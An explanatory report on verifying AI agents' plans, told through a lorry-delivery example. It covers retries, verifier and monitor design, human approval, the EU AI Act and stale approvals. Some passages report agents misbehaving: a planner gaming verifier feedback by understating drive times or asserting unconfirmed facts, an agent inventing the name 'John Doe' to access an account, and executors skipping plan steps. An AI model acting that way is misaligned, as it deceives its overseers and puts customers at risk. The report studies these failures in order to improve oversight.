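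Planners have improved a lot since then. In September 2024, Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati reported that OpenAI's o1-preview, a model trained to reason at length, solved about 98% of the block-stacking tasks and 53% of the disguised ones with no verifier. The original framework paper argued that language models can't plan by themselves, but this is no longer true for short puzzles. The loop is still used where an occasional failure would do serious harm. Soteria, for example, returns failed proofs to its planner for up to eight retries.

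### What retries cost

A retry gives the planner another chance to write a valid plan and the verifier another chance to approve an invalid one. The poor planner from the first section writes valid plans 30% of the time (*p* = 0.3). Its verifier approves 10% of invalid plans (*f* = 0.1) and 95% of valid ones (*a* = 0.95). Each attempt then has three possible outcomes:

- The verifier approves a valid plan, with probability *pa* = 0.285.
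- The verifier approves an invalid plan, with probability (1 − *p*)*f* = 0.07.
- The verifier rejects the plan, with probability *r* = 1 − 0.285 − 0.07 = 0.645.

The loop reaches a second attempt only if the verifier rejects the first plan, which has probability *r*. It reaches a third with probability *r*², and so on. If attempts are independent, the chance that the loop releases an invalid plan within *n* attempts is

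(1 − *p*)*f* × (1 + *r* + *r*² + … + *r*ⁿ⁻¹) = (1 − *p*)*f* × (1 − *r*ⁿ) / (1 − *r*)

With eight attempts, the chance of releasing an invalid plan is 0.07 × 0.970 / 0.355, or about 19%, compared with 7% for one attempt. The chance of releasing a valid plan rises from 28.5% to 78%. The invalid share of released plans stays at 19.7%, as in the first section, but the company releases far more plans. For the good planner (*p* = 0.8), eight attempts raise the chance of releasing an invalid plan only from 2% to 2.6%.

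Suppose a valid plan is worth *V* to the company and an invalid one does harm *H*. Ignoring the cost of planning, an attempt is worthwhile if 0.285*V* is greater than 0.07*H*, which means the harm must be less than about four times the value. If attempts are independent, this condition is the same for the eighth attempt as for the first.

Limits on retries make sense because tasks differ. Suppose half of the company's orders are impossible, like the one for 26 pallets in a lorry that holds 24, and the planner gets the other half right 60% of the time. The average success rate on the first attempt is still 30%, but retrying gives much worse results than it would if every order had a 30% chance.

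| Attempts allowed | Invalid plan released, all tasks alike | Valid plan released, all tasks alike | Invalid plan released, half impossible | Valid plan released, half impossible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.0% | 28.5% | 7.0% | 28.5% |
| 2 | 11.5% | 46.9% | 12.3% | 39.6% |
| 4 | 16.3% | 66.4% | 20.4% | 45.6% |
| 8 | 19.1% | 77.9% | 31.8% | 46.7% |

Between the fourth and eighth attempts, the loop releases one more valid plan per hundred tasks and eleven more invalid ones. At the eighth attempt, 98% of the plans the verifier approves are invalid, because nearly all the tasks that get that far are impossible. The planner is unlikely to stop by itself, since the models in the October 2026 study rarely identified impossible tasks.

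A sound verifier avoids this accumulation for everything in its specification, but more attempts make the planner more likely to find a gap in the specification.

### When feedback helps and when it backfires

The calculation assumes that the planner learns nothing from a rejection. If accurate reasons for rejection double its success rate to 60% from the second attempt onward, the system releases a valid plan within eight attempts for 89% of tasks and an invalid one for 11%.

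Feedback can also lead the planner to satisfy the verifier without fixing the plan. If the verifier objects that the driver exceeds 4 h 30 of driving, the planner could shorten the stated drive to B from 2 h 15 to 2 h, which brings the total to exactly 4 h 30. It could also write that A's staff will unload, though nobody has asked them. Either change would get past a verifier that relies on the plan for its facts. If this raises the false-accept rate to 30% from the second attempt onward and the planner's success rate stays at 30%, a system that allows eight attempts releases an invalid plan for 34% of tasks.

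The remedy is to take facts from sources the planner can't edit, as Rhodes's groundedness test requires. Durations can come from the route finder and driving hours from the tachograph. The verifier can also compare each draft with the last and flag any new factual claim, such as the one about A's staff, for someone to check.

### A verifier that approves by default

Some designers tolerate more false accepts so that the verifier rejects fewer good plans. Jiang and colleagues did this in a pilot for AgentCARD, their benchmark for teams of language models. The verifier reads the task, the list of tools and the plan. It checks that every part of the request has a step, that each step names a tool and its inputs, and that later steps use the results of earlier ones. The planner can revise the plan up to twice.

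The prompt instructs the verifier to approve any plan that could plausibly run and to object only to a specific defect that a different plan would fix. The stated reason is that language models asked to correct their own work tend to report faults that aren't there. GPT-4 did this to an extreme degree when judging graph colourings.

On a set of open-ended tasks with software tools, with MiniMax-M2.7 carrying out the plans, the teams scored as follows:

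| Planner | No verifier | GLM-5.1 verifies | GPT-5.4 verifies |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 69.9% | 74.5% | 83.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 80.4% | 75.3% | 80.4% |

The best team cost $0.039 per task, slightly less than the $0.042 for GPT-5.4 planning without a verifier, because checking a short plan takes less computation than writing one. Having GPT-5.4 check its own plans added cost but did not improve accuracy. Jiang and colleagues conclude that a verifier is worth its cost only if it could have planned the task better than the planner. Using the weaker GLM-5.1 as the verifier made GPT-5.4's results worse, even when GLM-5.1 was instructed to approve by default.

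The gain of up to 9.4% comes from questions about company finances, where a verifier raised one team's accuracy from 53.3% to 62.7% at a similar cost, $0.05 to $0.06 per task. The paper describes this as a gain over the strongest two-agent team, but its results include a two-agent team of small Qwen models that scored 60.0% for $0.009 per task. The gain over that team is 2.7 points, at more than five times the cost. On the tool tasks, the lead over the best two-agent team is 3.4 points. Both the 2.7-point and 3.4-point leads may be ties under the paper's rule, which treats teams as tied if their confidence intervals overlap.

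No team in the results gave its verifier a neutral or strict instruction, so the results can't show whether approving by default helped. Approving by default is sensible on a benchmark, where a wrong answer scores the same as no answer. If *H*, the harm from running an invalid plan, is zero, the executor might as well try every doubtful plan. If the harm is four times the value of running a valid plan, a plan is worth running only if it is at least 80% likely to be valid. A haulage company that faces a fine or a wasted day should therefore tell its verifier to reject or ask when in doubt.

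### Letting users set the rules

In *VeriPlan* (Lee, Porfirio and colleagues, 2025), the person who wants the plan decides which rules matter. The system, presented at the CHI conference on human-computer interaction, uses GPT-4 to write plans and a model checker to test them.

A user describes the task in ordinary English. GPT-4 extracts the rules, sorts them into categories such as "sequential order" or "fixed time", and translates each one into temporal logic and then into the language of the model checker PRISM. It then translates the rules back into English. The user ticks the correct ones and asks for a new translation of the others, and the checker uses only the ticked rules.

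This review can miss errors in the formulas, because the user sees only the English. For example, the formula in the paper's template for "There is a dinner party on Wednesday 6:00PM" uses the "eventually" operator. On the most natural reading, it requires a party at that time *or later*, so a plan with the party on Thursday would pass.

The user then sets a slider for how strictly each rule applies. At 100%, breaking the rule invalidates the plan. Below that, the rule is a preference, and the checker tests the plan against a random sample of rules that favors stricter ones. A plan that breaks a sampled preference can still pass, but the user gets a warning. The checker lists the broken rules, and GPT-4 revises the plan, for up to three attempts in total. After that, the user can change the rules or sliders and start again.

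Sliders suit preferences, such as having meetings in the morning, but they make it easy to relax a rule that should be fixed. In the paper's main example, a counsellor has to take three family members to another room. Hospital safety rules allow only one person to be moved at a time, and two of the pairs can't be left alone together. After some failed attempts, the counsellor lowers a rule to 50% so that two people can travel together. But the counsellor could obey every rule by bringing one person back and taking them across again later, a solution that one study participant found from the system's suggestions. A dispatcher might reasonably have a slider for how early the lorry leaves, but not for the 4 h 30 limit.

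Lee and colleagues tested VeriPlan with 12 people, who each used the full system and three reduced versions on two of three tasks (the hospital problem, a dinner party and a weekly schedule). Participants rated the full system significantly higher than GPT-4 alone on output, usefulness and satisfaction. Removing the rule review lowered the same three ratings, and five people gave up after at most two attempts because the system had misread their rules. Removing the sliders significantly lowered only the usefulness rating. Ratings for ease of use didn't differ significantly between versions.

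These are opinions, and the study doesn't report how many of the final plans were correct. People may also rate a system highly because a checker makes them feel safe. Several participants called the checker a safety net, but it helps only if its rules are right.

### Which plans should go to a person

A program can do the arithmetic better than a dispatcher can, so a person's time is best spent on cases that the program can't settle:

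- The verifier has rejected two or three plans for the same task. In the example where half the orders are impossible, 84% of the tasks that fail twice are impossible, and the dispatcher can ring the customer to change the order.
- The verdict depends on a missing fact, such as who unloads at A.
- A rule contains a judgement condition. Someone should mark these conditions in advance, because language models are unreliable at recognising them.
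- The plan needs an exception, or somebody wants to relax a rule.
- A mistake would be very costly or hard to undo, even if the verifier has approved the plan.

Rejected plans are also worth some rechecking. In the first section's example with the good planner, a dispatcher who rechecked plans would find one error in every 39 approved plans and one in every five or six rejected plans. Errors among the approved plans do more damage, but people find it harder to keep looking for them because they are rarer.

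The dispatcher needs enough evidence to answer a specific question without checking the whole plan. Suppose the planner proposes leaving at 08:00 and having A's staff unload while the driver rests for 45 minutes. The request for approval could look like this:

| Item | Content |
|---|---|
| Question | Will A's staff unload while the driver rests? |
| Why it matters | Unloading by the driver doesn't count as a break |
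| Source of the claim | The planner; nobody at A has confirmed it |
| If yes | The lorry reaches B at 13:30 with no margin, and misses the gate on about half of all days |
| If no | The driver has to unload and then rest, and the lorry arrives at 14:00, after the gate closes |
| Alternative | Leave at 07:00 and let the driver unload; the lorry is in time on about 98% of days |

An "approve" button next to the timetable would hide all of this. The last row suggests specific fixes, which ten of the 12 VeriPlan participants wanted to see along with the broken rules. Approval should apply only to the version the dispatcher saw, since the next draft may rely on different assumptions.

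### Approving too readily

People may approve a bad plan simply because a machine wrote it, which is called automation bias. *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* gave 48 people GPT-4's suggestions for block-stacking problems. Three people accepted incorrect suggestions, and two of them submitted these as their own plans. Some people saw correct suggestions, so the false-accept rate is higher than 3 in 48. It was about one in ten if two thirds of the suggestions were wrong, as in the main experiment. The suggestions made no significant difference to accuracy, time or mental effort, compared with 49 people who worked alone.

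Block stacking is easy to check by eye, but other tasks are harder to check. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), 248 people used an AI assistant for everyday tasks such as booking flights and making payments. The assistant wrote a plan and then carried it out, and people could step in at both stages. They often trusted plans that looked plausible but were wrong.

Habit may add to the problem. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that new users of Anthropic's coding agent let it act without step-by-step approval in about 20% of sessions, while experienced users did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, so they may have switched from approving each action to watching for trouble. That can work for code, which is usually easy to restore, but a dispatcher can't undo a drive to a locked gate. Asking for approval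 less often and more specifically should help, because a person who has to name who will unload at A can't just click "yes".

### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

European law will require human oversight for some AI systems. Article 14 of the AI Act covers "high-risk" systems, which must allow people to oversee them effectively while in use. The measures have to suit the risk, the system's autonomy and the context. The people in charge must be able to:

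- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- stay aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output;
- intervene or stop the system safely.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act doesn't generally require a person to approve each plan in advance. The exception is remote biometric identification, where two competent people must usually confirm a match before anyone acts on it. For other systems, approving plans is one way to provide oversight, but approval by a reviewer who has no time to read them would hardly meet the requirement that oversight be effective. Article 26 requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

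The high-risk category includes AI used as a safety component in certain regulated products, such as machinery and medical devices, and AI for listed purposes, such as recruitment, credit scoring and law enforcement. A program that only works out a lorry's timetable probably falls outside it. The program may be included if it also assigns trips to drivers, because the list covers systems that allocate work according to people's behaviour or personal traits. An airline's cancellation agent is unlikely to be included.

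These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for the listed purposes, but the EU has postponed them. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the listed purposes and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

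## What changes between approval and execution

A verifier approves a plan using the facts available at that moment, but the executor carries it out later, when some of those facts may no longer be true. Suppose the haulage company has approved the timetable that leaves at 07:00. The lorry reaches A at 09:30, the driver unloads and rests for 45 minutes, and the lorry arrives at B at 13:00. B's staff unload while the driver rests for another 45 minutes, and the driver then takes a direct road back to the depot, which takes 4 hours. The day's driving comes to 8 h 45. The limit is 9 hours, because the driver has already used both of the week's 10-hour days. The plan is valid, but it can still go wrong on the day:

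| What changes | In the lorry's case | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| The facts | A traffic jam adds 25 minutes to the drive to A | The day's driving comes to 9 h 10, which is unlawful |
| A tool or action doesn't work as described | A's dock, listed as open, is closed until 10:30 | With the same steps, the lorry reaches B at 14:00, after the gate has closed |
| The executor departs from the plan | The driver skips the rest at A | The driver covers 4 h 45 without a full break, which is unlawful |

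In each of these cases, the verifier correctly approved a valid plan, but the company carried it out in different conditions or did something else.

### How quickly approvals go out of date

*Approved Too Late* (Shraga, Eshel and Gorelik, 2026) measured how often approvals became invalid in five simulated systems that adjust themselves, such as a network of sensors and a program that assigns jobs to servers. The study took actions that were acceptable when a checker approved them and tested them against the system's state eight simulator steps later. Between 3.4% and 24.7% of the approvals had become invalid, depending on the system. A fixed rule, not a language model, made the approvals, so these failures are due to the passage of time alone.

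A step lasts longer in some systems than in others, so the figures can't be converted into a general expiry time. The effect of delay also varied by system. In the sensor network, nearly half of all verdicts, approvals and rejections alike, had changed after one step, and waiting longer made little difference. In a simulated online marketplace, the share of changed verdicts rose from 16.5% after one step to 32.7% after eight, so a faster verifier would help more there.

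### Executors that don't follow the plan

In software, the executor is often a language model that receives the plan as text and chooses each action itself. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (Oota, Herrera and colleagues, 2026) measures how often such an executor keeps to the plan. The study tested DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma-4-26B on simulated household tasks, two sets of website tasks and repairs to real software. Each model chose a style of planning, wrote a plan and then worked one action at a time, with the plan in its prompt but nothing to enforce it.

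A program then compared the plan with the actions and counted the plan as kept only if every checkable step matched an action in the declared order. Extra actions in between didn't matter. The table shows the share of runs that kept to the plan, averaged over three repetitions.

| Tasks | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3.6-35B | Gemma-4-26B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household tasks (ALFWorld, 134) | 27.4% | 23.7% | 21.5% |
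| Websites (Mind2Web, 1,341) | 44.6% | 36.1% | 28.2% |
| Software repairs (SWE-bench Verified, 500) | 25.4% | 23.5% | 12.1% |
| Websites (WebArena, 204) | 67.9% | 42.2% | 61.4% |

The paper summarises the results outside WebArena as 22% to 45%, which leaves out the 12.1% result. The models followed longer plans less often. On household tasks, they kept to 37% to 50% of plans with four or five steps, 5% to 21% of those with six or seven, and almost none of those with eight or more. Outside WebArena, they also typically kept to less than 25% of plans that divided the task into subgoals. In one run, the model skipped two steps of a fixed plan and carried on with the later ones.

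To check the matching program, two people independently judged 100 of the household runs. They agreed on 71% of them, a kappa of 0.35. The program agreed with each person about as well as they agreed with each other, with kappas of 0.31 and 0.34. Because the two people disagreed so often, whether a run "kept to the plan" is partly a matter of opinion, and differences of a few points in the table mean little. The drop from short plans to long ones is large enough to be real, though a longer plan also gives the program more chances to miss a step. The check didn't cover the websites or the software repairs, where the program used different matching rules.

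Departing from a plan isn't necessarily a violation. The tasks had no company policy to break, and some of the plans were meant to be revised along the way. But a verifier that approved these plans would have approved steps the models mostly didn't take.

Oota and colleagues also tested executors whose program code controls the order of the steps. With DeepSeek, an executor that ran a fixed plan completed 56% of household tasks, compared with 48% when the model only had the plan in its prompt. The best executor reached 92%, but it tried three or four plans, each from a reset environment, and kept the most promising result. A haulage company couldn't use this method, because it can't restart a delivery day to try another plan. Enforcing the order also doesn't ensure that the plan gets finished. Under a limit of 24 actions, the models completed every step of a fixed plan in only 54% to 73%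 of household tasks.

### What a runtime monitor can and cannot see

Because a runtime monitor works with the current facts, it catches many departures that a plan verifier can't know about.

The monitor is weak at enforcing obligations that fall due later. Suppose the driver skips the rest and wants to leave A at 10:00. The driver has driven for only 2 h 30, so leaving breaks no rule. The monitor can act only at 12:00, when the total reaches 4 h 30 and the lorry is 15 minutes from B. If there is somewhere to stop, the driver can take a 45-minute break there and still reach B at 13:00, as planned.

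Because of the traffic jam, the driver has already driven for 5 h 10 that day when the lorry is ready to leave B. This is under the 9-hour limit, so the monitor lets the lorry go. The rest of the route takes 4 hours, so the driver reaches the limit ten minutes from the depot and must stop there for the night. A check that added those 4 hours would have found the problem at B, where the company could still have sent a second driver or found a bed for the first.

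Dantas and colleagues describe a partial solution, ProbGuard, which learns from past runs how likely each situation is to lead to a violation. In simulated driving, it warned of violations up to 15.84 seconds ahead without false alarms. It needs earlier runs from the same kind of work, and it can only estimate the probability of a violation, not prove whether one will occur.

A monitor can also approve a correctly formatted action that contains made-up details, such as a refund to a customer number that nobody supplied.

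### The verifier tax

Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifier Tax*, studied what happens to whole tasks when a verifier blocks individual actions. They used τ-bench, the predecessor of the τ²-Bench suite, with 50 airline and 115 retail tasks, and two small open-weight models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B. Each model worked in three arrangements:

- It called the tools directly, with no verifier.
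- It also acted as planner and as verifier, but the verifier's prompt contained only general advice about correctness.
- The verifier's prompt also contained the company's procedural rules.

The verifier could reject an action up to three times in one turn. After the third rejection, the system carried out the last proposal anyway so that the conversation could continue. This happened in only 28 of the 2,970 conversations, a total that includes three runs of every arrangement.

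An audit program then looked for actions taken without checking the customer's identity, transactions made without the customer's explicit consent, and invented data. Each cell gives the share of tasks completed, followed by the safe success rate, which counts any of these as a violation.

| Model and tasks | No verifier | Verifier without the rules | Verifier with the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% / 0.0% | 25.3% / 0.7% | 23.3% / 0.0% |
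| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2% / 0.0% | 20.0% / 0.0% | 21.5% / 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% / 0.7% | 26.0% / 5.3% | 25.3% / 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9% / 2.6% | 5.5% / 4.4% | 5.5% / 2.9% |

The verifier blocked up to 94.1% of rule-breaking proposals (GPT-OSS-20B on retail tasks), but the safe success rate was below 5% in 11 of the 12 settings.

The main reason was invented identifiers. The audit found invented data in 93.7% of GPT-OSS-20B's retail conversations. In one of them, the customer wanted to change a delivery address but hesitated to share personal details. The agent made up the name John Doe and the postcode 12345 and used them to look up an account. The lookup succeeded, the agent finished the task, and the benchmark recorded a success.

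The verifier had little chance of preventing this. Its published prompt requires it to approve every tool that searches for a customer, because the agent needs those tools to establish who the customer is. The prompt doesn't tell the verifier to check where the name and postcode came from. The 94.1% can therefore hardly include these lookups, and violations can occur in nearly every conversation despite a high blocking rate. Sah and colleagues propose a check in ordinary code that rejects any identifier absent from earlier tool results. It would also have to accept details that the customer typed, because otherwise no one could log in.

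The audit has its own weakness, because Sah and colleagues cross-checked the program's labels with GPT-OSS-20B, one of the two models they were testing. A rate of invented data close to 100% would have justified having people check the labels.

### What the verifier actually cost

The table doesn't show that the verifier made the agents less successful, despite the name "verifier tax". Safe success was already close to zero without a verifier, and for GLM-4-9B on airline tasks it rose from 0.7% to about 5% with one. The measurable drawback was extra computation. Setups with a planner and a verifier made 1.6 to 2.2 times as many model calls and processed 2.0 to 2.8 times as much text.

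The paper also reports that agents rarely recover after a block, with rates from 21% down to nearly zero. The lowest rate is based on very few cases. After rejections that the paper classes as safety rejections, GPT-OSS-20B completed 32% of 25 airline tasks and none of three retail tasks. Another set of recovery rates, covering more rejections, ranges from 6% to 26%, close to the same agents' completion rates on all tasks. Conversations with a rejection but no tool error succeeded 18.7% of the time, compared with 21.3% for those with neither. The low recovery rates are therefore mostly due to the agents' low completion rates overall.

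Rejections did sometimes work as intended. In one airline conversation, a customer claimed to have booked ten hours earlier and wanted a full refund. The agent was about to cancel the booking, but the verifier rejected the cancellation because the records showed the booking was more than 24 hours old. The agent explained the policy, held to it when the customer insisted, and passed the case to staff, which was the correct outcome.

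More attempts would probably not have helped. In the 28 conversations with three rejections in a row, the verifier gave the same reason each time, and only one conversation succeeded. In a separate test with GPT-OSS-20B on retail tasks, raising the limit from 15 turns to as many as 80 left safe success at about zero.

### Do other studies find the same?

Dantas and colleagues found no independent replication of the result and rate its certainty "Very Low", their lowest rating, meaning further studies would probably produce substantially different figures. They cite two benchmarks with a related pattern. In one, the best agent completed fewer than 40% of tasks while obeying every safety constraint, although nothing was blocking its actions. In the other, an agent designed for safety narrowed the gap considerably.

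*AgentS4D* (2026) evaluates 20 combinations of model and agent software on office-style work. The agents completed 93.7% of the tasks, but 70.7% of the completed runs broke a safety boundary. The benchmark deliberately introduces risks, so the violation rate in ordinary work should be lower. The results still show that completing a task does not mean completing it safely, even for agents far more capable than the two that Sah and colleagues tested.

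It is less clear whether blocking actions helps or hurts. The best evidence of harm comes from *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026), which used small language models to decide whether an agent's tool calls could proceed. A model with about three billion parameters cut successful attacks from 45 to 4 in 949 runs, but only by intervening in 78% of the calls. On a set of office tasks where no attack succeeded with or without the model, using it lowered task success from 26.4% to 16.3%.

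Checks written as code have done better. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) reports that short Python rules can raise task success because they stop the agent from silently corrupting a database that it can't repair afterwards. *NOMOS* (2026) turned written policies into checks on tool calls and found a similar gain on airline tasks. The agents also became more consistent. Their chance of succeeding in all five attempts at a task, divided by their chance of succeeding in one, rose from 0.51 to 0.67. Retail success fell slightly. The shop allows one modification per order, so an agent that changes the items first can't then change the address, with or without a check.

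Giving the agent a permitted alternative, instead of only refusing an action, also seems to help. Agent-C (Dantas and colleagues) steers the model towards a permitted action while it is still writing the tool call. With Agent-C, GPT-5 obeyed the rules in 100% of cases, up from 83.7%, and its task success rose from 66.1% to 70.6%. Soteria, which combines a verified plan with a monitor, also raised the safe success rate.

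The figure of under 5% is therefore better evidence about two small models, and a verifier that approved every customer lookup, than about monitors in general. The measurement problem does carry over to other systems, because a company that counts only blocked actions won't notice tasks that its agents finish by another forbidden route.

### Rechecking before a step that can't be undone

The simplest protection is to check the plan's assumptions again just before each step that is hard to reverse. For the lorry, these are the three departures:

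| Before leaving | Facts to recheck | Test |
|---|---|---|
| The depot | A's dock hours, B's closing time, the driver's hours this week | The whole plan is still valid |
| A | The tachograph's record of the break, traffic on the way to B | The lorry arrives by 13:30 and the driver stays within 4 h 30 |
| B | The day's driving so far, the length of the drive back | The two add up to no more than 9 hours |

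These checks include the rest of the plan, unlike a monitor that tests only the next action, so they would have caught the effect of the traffic jam at B.

A recheck can be too strict. If any change to B's record cancelled the plan, a new telephone number for the gatehouse would stop the lorry from leaving the depot. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) compares strict and selective rechecks for 16 operations on computer systems, such as restarting a job or deleting a file. In each test, another program changed the data after the agent read it and before the agent acted. Some changes made the action unsafe and others were harmless.

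| What the check compares | Unsafe actions let through | Harmless changes that blocked the action | Actions completed safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether anything in the system has changed | 0% | 100% | 29.0% |
| Whether the record the agent read has changed | 0% | 80% | 38.1% |
| Whether the conditions for a safe action still hold | 0% | 0% | 74.4% |

All three checks ran as part of the write itself. When the software instead checked the conditions in a separate step before writing, 45.5% of the actions were unsafe, the same as with no check, because the researchers had timed the changes to fall between the check and the write. Changes fall there much less often in practice, but they can still happen even when the gap is short. A database can close the gap by testing and writing in one operation, but this isn't possible for a delivery, since B may change its hours while the lorry is on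 the road.

A condition check catches only the hazards its conditions cover. Zheng and colleagues added five hazards that their conditions didn't mention, and all five got through. The check also shouldn't rely on the agent's account of what it read. When the models had to repeat the record's version number, Phi-4-mini wrote a different number in 43.7% of its proposals. Some of the wrong numbers matched the changed record by chance, and unsafe writes got through in 14.7% of the decisions. When the software kept the number itself, no unsafe writes got through.

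### Approvals that expire

Rechecking every fact all the time is expensive, so an approval can instead carry an expiry time. Shraga and colleagues estimate it from how much room the plan has and how fast the situation is changing:

validity period = safety margin / average recent change per step

The lorry is due at B 30 minutes before the gate closes. If the estimated arrival time has been moving by 5 minutes every 15 minutes, the approval lasts 90 minutes. If a delay reduces the margin to 10 minutes, it lasts 30 minutes. This period starts when the data is read, not when the verifier approves the plan, so an approval at 06:50 that relies on traffic data from 06:00 has already used 50 minutes of it.

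With this rule, the share of approvals that had become invalid after eight steps fell from 3.4–24.7% to 0–1.8%. The rule can't guarantee safety because it uses the average change, and an event such as a motorway accident can cause a much larger one. It also discards some approvals that would have stayed valid, though this didn't reduce average performance in the sensor network.

Some events should end an approval at once. *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) describes a system that ties each approval to the state of the data and lets it be used only once. If a manager approves an invoice payment and the company then blocks the supplier, the approval no longer authorises the payment. Because each approval works only once, a program that retries after a lost connection cannot pay twice.

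### Replanning from the current state

When an assumption fails, the planner needs to start from what has happened so far. Suppose the lorry reaches A at 09:30 and finds the dock closed until 10:30. If the driver keeps to the old steps and rests after unloading, the lorry reaches B at 14:00. But the driver can rest from 09:30 to 10:15 while the dock is closed, unload from 10:30 to 11:00, and reach B at 13:15. The new plan is lawful because the driver has a full break before the second drive. Under the delay assumptions from the section on feasibility, the lorry gets through the gate about 91% of the time.

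Approval of the old plan doesn't carry over to the new one, which needs a full check because it depends on the dock opening at 10:30, a condition that wasn't in the original plan. *The Detour Is the Danger* (2026), a study of how agents recover from failures, describes a system that gives every checked recovery plan an identifier that works once. If the relevant data or permissions have changed since the check, the system rejects the plan as out of date. Otherwise it checks the plan again and then tests each operation just before carrying it out. *Proactive AI* (2026) applies a similar rule to a conversational assistant. A plan built on an older state takes no effect, not even in part, and the next decision starts from the latest state.

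An executing agent can have the new facts and still follow the old plan. *Fresh Memory, Stale Plans* (2026) tested agents that hand work to each other. In 15 of the 28 runs where the plan came from an outdated requirement, the executing agent had the revised requirement in its memory but still took the wrong action from the old plan. A common safeguard, which tracks what each agent has read, missed all 30 conflicts after a handover because the receiving agent had never read the old requirement. A system that stored each plan with the versions of the facts behind it caught them. Refreshing one agent's information corrected that agent's action in 28 of 30 tasks, but none of the tasks were completed because another agent further down the line was still using the old facts.

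The lorry's plan should therefore record "B closes at 13:30, confirmed on Monday" next to the arrival time, so that a change to B's hours flags every plan that relies on them. The dispatcher also has to tell B's staff the new arrival time. Sometimes no valid plan remains. If A's dock opened only at 11:00, the lorry would reach B at 13:45 at the earliest, and the company would need a fallback it had already checked, such as bringing B's pallets back to the depot.

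## Measuring how reliable a verifier is

To measure how often its verifier is wrong, a company has to collect valid and invalid plans, establish the correct verdict for each, run the verifier on them, and count the false accepts and false rejects. A mistake at any of these steps can make the verifier look much better or worse than it is.

### Collecting the plans

The planner's own mistakes make the most realistic test, but someone has to find them first. Planting defects is quicker because the tester breaks a valid plan in a known way, and so already knows the correct verdict and the type of fault.

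*VerifierBench* has 4,993 test cases for 222 tasks. The programs it tests judge tool calls, changes to data and code, not plans, but its four groups of cases would suit the lorry too:

| Group | Cases | What it could contain for the lorry |
|---|---|---|
| Reference solution | 222 | Leave at 07:00; the driver unloads at A, then rests for 45 minutes |
| Valid variants | 1,344 | The same trip with 15 minutes' rest at A and 30 on the road to B |
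| Ordinary errors | 2,629 | Leave at 08:00 with no break |
| Attacks | 798 | Understate the drive to B so that the driving total comes to 4 h 30 |

Valid variants are easy to neglect when testing a verifier. In one banking task, GPT-6 Astra wrote a checking program whose list of permitted tools left out a harmless lookup, so it rejected all nine valid solutions. The model tested the program before submitting it, but its sample solution left out the same lookup, and it never got a valid solution to pass. The person or model that writes a verifier therefore shouldn't be the only one to write its test plans.

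All 19 models had this weakness. Their programs rejected 79% to 96% of the invalid solutions, depending on the model, but accepted only 21% to 70% of the valid ones. In the records the researchers analysed in detail, 88% to 96% of the false rejects came from programs that rejected every case of their task.

### Establishing the true verdicts

A sound validator such as VAL gives consistent verdicts with very little computation, but any error in its PDDL files carries over to the labels. Experts can label conditions that require judgement, but they often disagree. Executing the plan once proves little, though execution seems the most direct method. The 08:00 timetable gets the lorry through B's gate on about 84% of days, so one success would not show that the plan has enough margin. Nor would it show that the driver's hours were lawful. A company also executes only the plans its verifier approves,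 so its delivery records can reveal false accepts but never false rejects.

Expert labels need checking as well. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) looked for faults in conversations with an agent that takes food and drink orders. In one batch, the first reviewers raised 147 suspected faults. Other reviewers then tried to refute each one, and only 85 remained.

The audit behind *VerifierBench* removed 45 of the original 267 tasks because the benchmarks they came from scored them wrongly. In 35 of these, the scoring program counted skipped tests as passed. Two of the audit's checks are easy to copy:

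- Run trivial verifiers on the test set: one that accepts everything, one that rejects everything, and one that accepts only the reference plan. If any of them gets a good score, the set lacks some kind of plan.
- Remove one rule at a time from the program that supplies the true verdicts. If the company deletes the 4 h 30 limit and no verdict changes, no plan in the set tests that limit.

### Benchmarks with wrong answers

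Published test sets contain errors too. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents*, which first appeared in December 2025, describes faults in Natural Plan, a Google benchmark for scheduling meetings and trips. Some of its calendar tasks have several valid meeting times, but the benchmark lists only one as correct.

The trip tasks have an ambiguous rule about travel days. The benchmark counts a travel day as a day in both cities, while GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini count it only for the city the traveller leaves. Suppose someone wants four days in each of three cities. The trip takes ten days under the benchmark's rule, because the two travel days count twice, but twelve under the models' rule, so a ten-day request looks impossible.

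The rule may explain why, in the same paper, GPT-5.4 solved 5% of the trip tasks and Gemini 3 Flash solved 98%, although the two were much closer on the calendar and meeting tasks. The models may differ mainly in how they count travel days, but nobody tested this.

If a company tested a verifier against such labels, it would record a false accept whenever the verifier approved a valid meeting time that the benchmark didn't list. Testing each plan against the constraints, instead of comparing it with one expected answer, avoids this error. When a verdict and a label disagree, someone should check the original request to see which is right. A sample of the agreements needs the same review, because the label and the verdict can be wrong in the same way. Reviewing only the disagreements would miss those cases and overstate the verifier's reliability.

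### What accuracy hides

Accuracy depends on the mix of plans. In *VerifierBench*, 3,427 of the 4,993 cases are invalid, so a program that rejected everything would be right 69% of the time. The benchmark instead uses a score that gives such a program nothing:

normalised balanced accuracy = % of valid cases accepted + % of invalid cases rejected − 100

A perfect verifier scores 100. GPT-6 Astra did best of the 19 models in the main comparison, at 62.1.

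Even this score combines two errors that have different consequences. Programs written by Kimi K3 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored almost the same, 53.4 and 52.9. Kimi K3's programs accepted 70% of the valid solutions and failed to reject 17% of the invalid ones. GPT-5.6 Sol's accepted 57% of the valid ones but failed to reject only 4% of the invalid ones. A haulage company worried about fines would much prefer GPT-5.6 Sol's programs.

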